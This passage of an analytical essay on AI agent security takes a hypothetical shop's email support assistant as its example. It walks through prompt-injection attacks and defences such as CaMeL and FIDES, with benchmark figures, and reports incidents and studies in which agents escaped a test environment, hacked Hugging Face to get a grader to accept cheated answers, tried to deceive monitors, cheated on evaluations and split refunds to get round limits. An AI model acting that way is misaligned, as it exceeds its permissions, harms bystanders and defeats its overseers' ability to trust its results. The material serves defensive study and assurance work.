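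*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), presented at the same workshop, describes lessons from eight years of collecting public reports of AI incidents for one database. McGregor separates accidents from misuse and security incidents, and thinks accidents are politically the hardest to collect because someone could sue a company using the same records that help it improve its product. Companies share security information more readily. This may be one reason AI security has better institutions than AI safety, whatever the merits of the two approaches.

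He also found that misuse can become a security matter. If someone gets a hosted model to answer a kind of request it has a rule against answering, the event counts as a security incident. The same request to a model without that rule would only be misuse, so the category depends partly on what the maker has promised.

### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", their new name for AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new name covers the same technologies as before, so an SI agent is not necessarily more intelligent than a person.

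According to National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action, so the agencies treat an agent's action as instructed if it obeys a prompt injection or a backdoor. An event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one is a near-miss. Unlike a cybersecurity incident, which targets a system or its information, a control incident originates in the AI system.

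The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, which is what the assistant's makers have to worry about. The practices are not mainly for products like the assistant, although deployers can use them, but it helps to see how similar events would fall into different categories:

| Event | Likely category |
|---|---|
| An email contains a hidden instruction and the assistant pays £45 | Cybersecurity incident |
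| The assistant confuses two order numbers and pays the wrong customer | Malfunction |
| Nobody tells it to, but the assistant splits a £90 refund in two to get round the £50 limit | Control incident, if the sum counts as significant |
| A customer uses the assistant to write threats to a neighbour | Misuse, or a security incident if the assistant has a rule against it |

An auditor who saw only the shop's bank statement might be unable to tell the first three apart, but the company would respond differently to each. It might block the sender of the hostile email, add a check on order numbers, or ask why a model would treat a limit as an obstacle.

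Agents have also gone beyond their instructions outside the United States. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to accept it. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products on sale.

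### The Hugging Face break-in

Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a test environment that should have had no internet connection and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research. It describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. About 1,200 agents communicated on the board and some 700 joined the attack, according to the investigators' figures in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to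 think*.

No person had told the agents to attack anyone. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that some of the test problems were impossible, and that the agents tried to get an automated grader to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. The break-in became part of that effort.

For Hugging Face this was a security incident. US agencies define one by its effect, as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information "without lawful authority". The definition does not mention motive, so it applies whether or not software can intend harm. The intruder was a group of agents pursuing a test score, but that made little difference to Hugging Face's response. Like any company after a break-in, it had to find out how the intruder got in, change the stolen credentials and fix the vulnerability.

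For OpenAI, this was what would now be called a control incident, though the term did not exist in July. Repairing the test environment would keep the next agents in, but it would not explain why hundreds of agents treated another company's servers as acceptable targets. OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it, according to an MIT Technology Review report described in Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. If they are right, part of the remedy has to be in the training, which security teams do not usually handle. OpenAI was also a victim, since the agents got into a cluster of its own computers and obtained credentials that exposed some of its internal data, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

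The investigation shows how far outside assurance still depends on the company under examination. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI set the terms, limiting the investigators to the single week of the attack and to a few days in its offices. They could not have read the records by hand in that time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk of METR found the model's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The investigators noticed no lies from the model but were not confident that they would have caught them, Mother Jones reports.

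The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR instead wants companies to log every such incident and independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and study the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's proposal is closer to an air crash investigation than to the response to a data breach, though it requires the kind of access that the UK's assurers lack.

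### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

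OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

Much in the complaint supports the cybersecurity view. Bonta rejects the "science fiction" version of the story and blames a company that failed to secure and monitor a dangerous test, which is the sort of negligence Lai and Spring would recognise. But the Associated Press quotes a passage alleging that OpenAI's models fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. Those would be faults in the models even in a perfect test environment. Either way, the state holds the maker responsible for what its product does to others. This goes further than CISA's principle about customers, because Hugging Face was a bystander.

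The lawsuit may also affect how much force the October practices gain. National Law Review predicts that the practices, though voluntary, will become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. They would be hard to apply to this case because the agencies published them three months after the break-in.

### Whether the practices are security under another name

A defender of the cybersecurity view could cite the October practices as support. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should give agents the least access they need, let them reach only approved network addresses, route that traffic through a monitored gateway, and plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. National Law Review adds tamper-resistant logs and the replacement of any credentials an agent has obtained. The agencies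 built the practices on SP 800-61 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A security engineer from 2015 would understand nearly all of them, though the assumption that the intruder starts on the inside might be unfamiliar.

Some of the advice, however, has no obvious counterpart in older practice. The agencies want developers to monitor an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and to have models from a different family check the findings of an investigation. They also want developers to recover from incidents during training in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time, which is not a concern when restoring an ordinary server from a backup.

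Even familiar security measures may work less well on AI systems, according to the May workshop findings summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Ordinary monitoring of networks and accounts can miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that holds permissions on several services. Investigators can also struggle to reproduce an incident, because a model may respond differently under similar conditions. So the prevention in the October practices is mostly security work, but the diagnosis and repair mostly are not. This is consistent with a wide view of assurance in which security supplies many of the tools, but also with cybersecurity expanding to cover diagnosis and repair as its practitioners learn new skills.

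### Telling an instructed agent from an uninstructed one

The definition of a control incident has a practical weakness, because responders have to act before they know the cause. Suppose the shop discovers that the assistant issued 300 refunds overnight. The cause may be a hostile email, a bad update, or the model finding its own way round a rule. An expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, makes this objection in an article the company sponsored, which Lebanon 24 summarises. At the time of an incident, the agent's intent is usually unknown, and investigators have to work from an account, its permissions and a list of actions. They should start by asking whose credentials the agent used.

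BeyondTrust sells products for controlling credentials, so it has an interest in that answer, but the answer is surely right for the first hour. The shop should switch off refunds and withdraw the assistant's access whatever the cause. The cause matters later, when the company decides what to change. If it blames a hostile email and blocks the sender, but the model evaded its limits on its own, the model will do it again. If it retrains the model when the cause was an email, the fraudster can try another shop that uses the same assistant.

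The security executive Ariel Parnes (2026) makes a different complaint in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But this helps only if the developer notices the compromise. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked through multiple systems over two months without anyone realising. Their victims had to rely on conventional security, and could not have known whether the intruder was acting on someone's orders.

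### Where the three views part

The three views give the company much the same advice about passwords, permissions and logs. They disagree on questions of fact, including whether developers can repair models. If developers could remove a model's tendency to evade limits, and show that it was gone, a control incident would be an ordinary bug and NIST's Part B might end up much like Part A. So far nobody has shown that a fault in a large model is gone, the way the NGINX developers could show that theirs was.

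The views also differ on how far the design of the surrounding system can contain a model. The break-in shows that agents escaped one test environment, but if California is right that the environment was flawed, it does not show that they would escape a good one. Even well-engineered containment only restricts what a model can do, and does not ensure that the model does its permitted tasks well. The £50 limit holds against both a hostile email and a scheming model, but it does not help a customer whose valid £20 claim the assistant refuses.

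The views also differ on what evidence justifies confidence. On the cybersecurity view, the company would spend its budget on testing the whole system for weak points. Those who think models need their own security methods would pay for attackers who adapt to the model's defences, and a safety engineer would want a large sample of ordinary emails, with errors counted separately for different groups of customers. To divide the money sensibly, the company would need to know how often each kind of failure happens in products like its own. McGregor proposes measuring harm relative to use, like accidents per mile for self-driving cars. Until somebody does this for support assistants, the company will have to divide its budget largely by judgement.

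## Whether a secure system can be built around an insecure model

The company selling the support assistant can assume that some email will eventually fool its model, and use ordinary code to limit the consequences. David C wants designers to put more effort into such safeguards than into keeping hostile text away from the model. He also wants the safeguards to be deterministic, meaning they apply the same rule every time and don't depend on a language model's judgement.

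Under Willison and Bista's rule, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The assistant could then only pass refund requests on, but the decision to refund still has to depend on the email. Designers therefore split the work between a component that reads the email but cannot act and another that can act but never reads the email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) requires such designs to make it impossible for untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

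### A malicious email in an unprotected design

Suppose a fraudster writes that order 4417 is three weeks late, and adds a paragraph made to look like a note from the shop's head office. In the note, the fraudster asks for a refund on every purchase ever made on the account and a list of this week's delivery addresses.

In the usual design, a single model works in a loop. It reads the shop's instructions and the email, chooses a tool, reads what the tool returns and chooses again, so everything it has read can influence each choice. If it treats the note as an instruction, it looks up the account, finds twelve orders of £30 and calls the refund tool twelve times. The £50 limit in the payment code does not stop this, because each refund is below it. The model then fetches the addresses and puts them in its reply.

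Existing techniques can prevent some of this damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders, and one of their suggestions is to block its access to other customers' data during a session. This is ordinary access control, and it follows directly from the privilege rule. It would have protected the addresses even from a completely hijacked model, but it would not have stopped the twelve refunds.

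### How CaMeL divides the work

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and co-authors at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, which runs as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the trusted request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
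2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools. It returns its answer in a fixed form, such as an order number, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
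5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

For the assistant, the program might look like this:

```
email = read_next_email()
number = quarantined_model("Extract the order number", email)
order = look_up_order(number)
if order.customer == email.sender and order.days_late > 10:
    issue_refund(order)
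reply = quarantined_model("Write a polite reply", email, order)
send_email(email.sender, reply)
```

This program already exists when the fraudster's email arrives, and it has no line that refunds a whole account or exports addresses. Even if the quarantined model treats the entire fake note as genuine, the most it can do is return something other than 4417. If it returns a sentence, the lookup fails.

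A cleverer fraudster would make it return the number of a stranger's order. The refund then fails, because the buyer and the sender do not match. But the last two lines still run, and the quarantined model, still obeying the email, might copy the stranger's address into the reply. This is what the tags are for. The order's tag lists the stranger as its only permitted reader outside the shop, the reply inherits that restriction, and the policy on outgoing email refuses to send it to anyone else. (The check on the sender assumes that the shop can detect a forged address, which is an old problem with email and not one that CaMeL solves.)

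CaMeL treats its user as honest and other people's documents as the source of danger. That suits a personal assistant, but in customer support the person writing in may be the attacker. If the shop passed each email to the planning model as the user's request, the model would write the fraudster's refunds into the program. The trusted request therefore has to come from the shop. Since its rule for late parcels is the same every day, the shop could have the planning model write the program once, ask an engineer to review it, and reuse it for every email about a late parcel. The result is close to conventional software that calls a language model to read and write English, and I suspect most of its security would come from that conventional design.

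### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. They count CaMeL as an example of the fifth way listed in this table.

| Pattern | How the assistant would use it | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches each message to one of a few fixed actions, such as sending a tracking link, and never sees the result | Requests the designers did not foresee |
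| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it sees any untrusted data | Changing course afterwards; the data can still alter what goes into each call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only a yes or no, and ordinary code counts the answers | Tasks that need the emails read together |
| Dual model | One model plans, another reads without tools, and the planner handles the results only by name | The planner's ability to look at what it is handling |
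| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program | Actions that no branch of the program provides for |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message before writing the reply | Replies that respond to how the customer put the question |

For the furniture chatbot, the paper suggests the action selector and context minimisation, which suit a case where the customer might be the attacker. An action selector would make the assistant very safe but limited. It could offer a tracking link or open a return, but a customer with a more complicated problem, such as two partly delivered orders and a discount code, would need a human clerk.

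### Tests on AgentDojo and its descendants

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work with email, banking, messaging and travel tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for an attacker who plants text in the data. Researchers measure how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, and how often attacks succeed. Debenedetti and co-authors first evaluated CaMeL on this benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the outcome as much better security than tool filtering or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

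*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of CaMeL, found a much larger penalty. It ran CaMeL on three of AgentDojo's four areas against an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds and learned only whether each one had worked.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
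| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, but it stopped nearly all attacks. The few that succeeded were all in the travel area, where many tasks involve making a recommendation, so a false sentence in the answer may be enough for an attack to work.

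These are mostly small, cheap models, and CaMeL's planner has the difficult task of writing a program for data it has never seen. Stronger models lose less. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered scores by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They first had to add a description of what every tool returns, because a planner cannot write code to unpack a result unless it is given the format. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, co-authored the study, so this test is less independent than Ma and colleagues'.

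Protection also takes time and computing. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, because its programs are longer than an ordinary tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version for agents that operate a computer screen used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

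### Cheaper successors

CaMeL's drawbacks come largely from fixing the whole plan in advance, and several newer systems relax that requirement. Progent limits which tools an agent may call, using rules it derives from the user's request and can update as the agent works. In Ma and colleagues' test, it reduced task completion by only 4 to 11 percentage points but let through up to 7.7% of the adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack disguised as a policy succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Task completion fell from about 45% to about 26%. The study did not test an attack that uses only tools the agent already has permission to call, as a refund fraudster would.

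FIDES, from Microsoft researchers, keeps the planner in the loop and instead labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and with a level of secrecy. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release that May as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework. The announcement gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on a public website. An attacker files a report with a hidden request to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The agent may well be fooled into opening the file, but the file's contents are labeled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public material, so the software blocks the comment before it appears.

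The strictness of the rules matters as much as the mechanism that enforces them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo with the same GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy, which forbids consequential actions once anything untrusted is in the agent's context, and 62.5% under the paper's own policy, which is based on where data came from. It completed 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defence.

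Even these figures depend on how well the data was labelled. In its experiments, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the FIDES paper, labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. This gives a clear baseline, but a company with a real product doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will target.

### What the guarantee covers

Write T for the trusted request and U for the untrusted text. In the unprotected design, the model picks each action after reading both:

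next action = model(T, U, everything done so far)

In CaMeL the untrusted text enters only after the plan is complete:

actions = run(plan(T), U)

So U can decide which path the interpreter takes through the plan, but cannot add a path. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from conventional security for restricting a program to permitted paths. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such agents, reaches the same result for the two-model design, where an injection cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong.

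Unlike the protection suggested by a low score on an attack benchmark, this protection does not weaken when somebody builds a better attacking model, because it does not depend on how persuasive the email is. It still requires the interpreter to work correctly, the tags to be right and the planner never to receive untrusted text.

A wrong answer from the quarantined model can still do harm, because the plan uses it. This hardly matters for late parcels, since the delivery date comes from the shop's database. But when a customer says a heater arrived broken, the shop may have no other evidence. In that case, a fraudster who hijacks the model gains little more than they would by lying, and the shop needs the same safeguards it already uses against false claims, such as asking for the heater back.

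Attackers can also choose which branch of a legitimate plan an agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They hid fake cookie pop-ups inside advertisements, and an agent whose plan included dismissing cookie pop-ups clicked on them, as planned, and landed on the attacker's website. They tried cross-checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model for its opinion, but both kinds of attack they built could still get past these checks.

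Branches can leak secrets too. Suppose the assistant's plan sends one of two harmless standard replies, depending on a yes or no from the quarantined model, and that model can also see a stranger's record. A fraudster can tell it to answer yes only if the stranger lives in London. The choice of reply then reveals whether the stranger lives there, even though no private text leaves the shop. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags miss this leak if they track data but not the conditions that decided which line ran. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found gaps of this kind in CaMeL's interpreter, and a second leak in the way it retries after a refusal.

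### Where the rules come from

The interpreter enforces whatever policy it has, including a bad one. A policy that no refund may depend on an email would block every refund. One that checked the amount but not the buyer would let a fraudster trigger refunds on strangers' orders. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, which makes it awkward to state rules about a sequence of calls, such as paying nothing until the warehouse has cancelled the parcel. Their extension checks the plan against such rules before any of it runs, and sends a faulty plan back to the planner with an example of what would go wrong. The check sometimes rejects safe plans.

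A missing rule can be worse than a bad one. Microsoft's release treats any unlabelled data source as trusted and public. If nobody labelled the tool that fetches customers' emails, the system would treat the fraudster's note as the developer's own words. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults calls for the opposite default, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the setting.

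Microsoft's software can ask a person to approve an action instead of refusing it. In its basic mode, however, it treats everything the agent does after reading untrusted text as tainted. Because the agent reads untrusted text all day, a strict rule on refunds would require a clerk to approve every one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant person can miss data hidden in a draft email as invisible characters. Approval probably works best when it is rare, so the policies have to be precise enough to leave few doubtful cases.

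The protection can also fail when one protected agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to also email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly handled the text as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third, which sends messages. Although each agent followed CaMeL's rules, the third treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its trusted user and added the extra email to its plan.

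Their repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. The repair lowered the task completion rate on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 percentage points.

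### Whether open-ended agents can work this way

The hardest tasks for these designs are those where the right plan depends on the untrusted text. Ma and colleagues sort AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. A user may specify everything ("change my address to this one"), leave a detail to be looked up ("pay the bill in this file"), or leave the action itself open ("do all the tasks on my to-do list at this web page"). The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded against their undefended GPT-4o-mini agent 43% of the time on the first kind of task, 64% on the second and 88% on the third, though the last figure comes from only 24 cases.

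Defences such as Progent remove most of that difference, partly by giving the agent read-only access on many of the open tasks, which keeps it safe by preventing it from doing the job. Better engineering may not solve this problem. A user who asks an agent to follow instructions on a web page wants it to obey text written elsewhere, and no rule about instructions and data can separate the items the user would have wanted from the one an attacker added. The system can check who was able to edit the page and whether each action stays within limits the user set beforehand.

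On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Ma and colleagues found that Progent cut the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with one model and from 36.7% to 1.7% with another. ROPE checks whether the sensitive inputs to an action trace back to the user. With ROPE, the same models completed 43.3% and 25.0% of tasks, and it stopped at least 97% of attacks. That is the most encouraging result for flexible agents so far, but several of ROPE's creators also ran the test.

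Foerster and colleagues are more hopeful about planning in advance. They found that many of the situations an agent meets when operating a computer are predictable enough to prepare for, even though the agent seems to need to look at the screen before every click. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The protected agent completed 57% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt the figure was 28%, which is more relevant to a user who wants one flight booked and can't choose the best of five attempts.

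Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. The evidence since 2025 mostly supports this, although protection prevents fewer tasks from being completed as planners improve. The benefit is also hard to see on ordinary benchmarks for the strongest models. In the tests with teams of agents, the standard attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time without CaMeL, and never against GPT-5.5. A company using CaMeL would therefore give up perhaps 13 percentage points of task completion to guard against more determined attackers, who adapt their injections to the agent. That may be worth doing to protect the customer database but not to prevent a wrongful £30 refund.

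The support assistant does not need to be open-ended. Late parcels, damaged goods and missing items could each have a reviewed program, and a quarantined model could sort incoming emails among them. If that model were hijacked, the worst result would be an email going to the wrong program. Any other email could go to an agent that can read the customer's own records and draft a reply but cannot make payments, and a clerk would decide. The usefulness of this design depends on the share of emails that fit the programs, which the company can check in last year's inbox before it builds anything.

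## What testing and monitoring can establish

However the company sets up the support assistant, a language model still reads the emails, and its mistakes will sometimes cost money or turn away an honest customer. Reading the surrounding code cannot show how often this will happen, so the company has to run the assistant on emails and check what it does, both before release and for as long as shops use the product.

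### What a pass means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring the answers. For the assistant, it might be 1,000 old complaints, each paired with the decision an experienced clerk made. If the assistant agrees with the clerk on 980 of them, it scores 98%. To conclude that 98% of future decisions will be right, the company must assume that future complaints will resemble the old ones and that the assistant could not score well without doing the task.

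That last assumption can fail in ways the designers did not foresee. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search through old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. Some models had passed by finding the answer online. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and submitted the secret string it contained. Others had exploited the scoring program. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead flooded it with random data until the server stopped responding.

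Successful cheating of this sort appeared in at least 4.8% of the records for one set of hacking tasks, and in about 0.3% or fewer for two other benchmarks. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and NIST warns that the problem may grow as models get better at finding loopholes. The effect on scores can be large. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* cites a Scale AI test in which blocking access to a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

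Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement, so a model can cheat without breaking any rule it was given. Suppose the company tests the assistant on last year's complaints but forgets that the order database records which orders the clerks refunded. The assistant looks up each order, as it should, and finds the right answer there. Its score will be excellent but almost useless as a measure of how well it would handle new complaints.

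A low score is also open to doubt. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether the same model could solve more tasks with more engineering. This matters when a tester wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous.

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2025 review. If a tester gets the assistant to pay out £45 it should not have paid, the company knows that this can happen, but if five testers try for a week and fail, it knows only that those five people failed in that week. CSET noted that people nonetheless often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. CSET also found no agreed best practices for red teaming, so clean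 reports from two companies may not be comparable. It suggested having the team attack an unguarded version of the model too. If the team can't break that version either, its failure against the guarded one is not much evidence that the guard works.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that AI red teams mostly attack finished models, whereas the practice began in the military to challenge plans. They propose starting red teaming before the design stage, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and continuing until the product is retired. A team working this way might have asked why the assistant had to issue refunds itself, a question that testing it with hostile emails would not have raised.

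Public competitions bring in far more attackers than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants sent 1.8 million prompt injections to 22 agents in 44 scenarios. The researchers built a benchmark from the results, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested. They found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, so a company cannot substitute a good score on ordinary tasks for a security test.

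Testing a model with attacks that worked on last year's models may make it look safer than it is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an example from January 2025, in which the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks against that model on some of the tasks and tried them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

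Automated attack search, which Nasr and colleagues used to retest published defences, replaces the human tester with a program. The program can make many more attempts than people can, but a clean result is still only evidence about that program and its budget. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss others because it got stuck or attacked the wrong part of the system. The company gets a list of failures without any estimate of how often they will happen.

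### How many clean trials are enough

To estimate a failure rate, the company needs a random sample of the kind of email it will receive. Suppose the assistant takes a wrong action on a fraction p of such emails. If the emails are independent, the probability that it handles n of them without a wrong action is (1 − p)ⁿ.

After a clean run, large values of p are implausible, because they would probably have produced a failure. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which

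(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1%. If the shops using an email assistant receive 50,000 emails a day between them, that still allows up to 50 wrong actions a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 trials cannot show that it is. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and even a rate of one in a million would mean a wrong action about every 20 days. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

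Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours, so a single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

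Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no previous opinion should believe after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing comes out as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A thousand hours of perfect operation therefore justifies only even odds on the next thousand.

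Repairing faults during testing helps less and less, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except another long run without failures. The assistant's makers face this problem whenever the laboratory replaces the model.

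The company can at least test faster than an aircraft manufacturer, because three million emails are only 60 days' traffic and it can run many copies of the assistant at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that very low failure rates become measurable when a system handles few inputs and engineers can test it much faster than real time. But somebody has to decide whether each action was right. At a minute per email, checking three million emails would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of one clerk's working time.

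A second model could do the checking, but it would miss some errors. If it catches only a fraction s of the wrong actions, a run of n actions in which it finds no errors supports an upper bound on the error rate of 3/(s·n) instead of 3/n. A checker that misses half the errors would raise a bound of 0.1% to 0.2%. The company can measure s only by having people recheck a sample that includes enough real errors.

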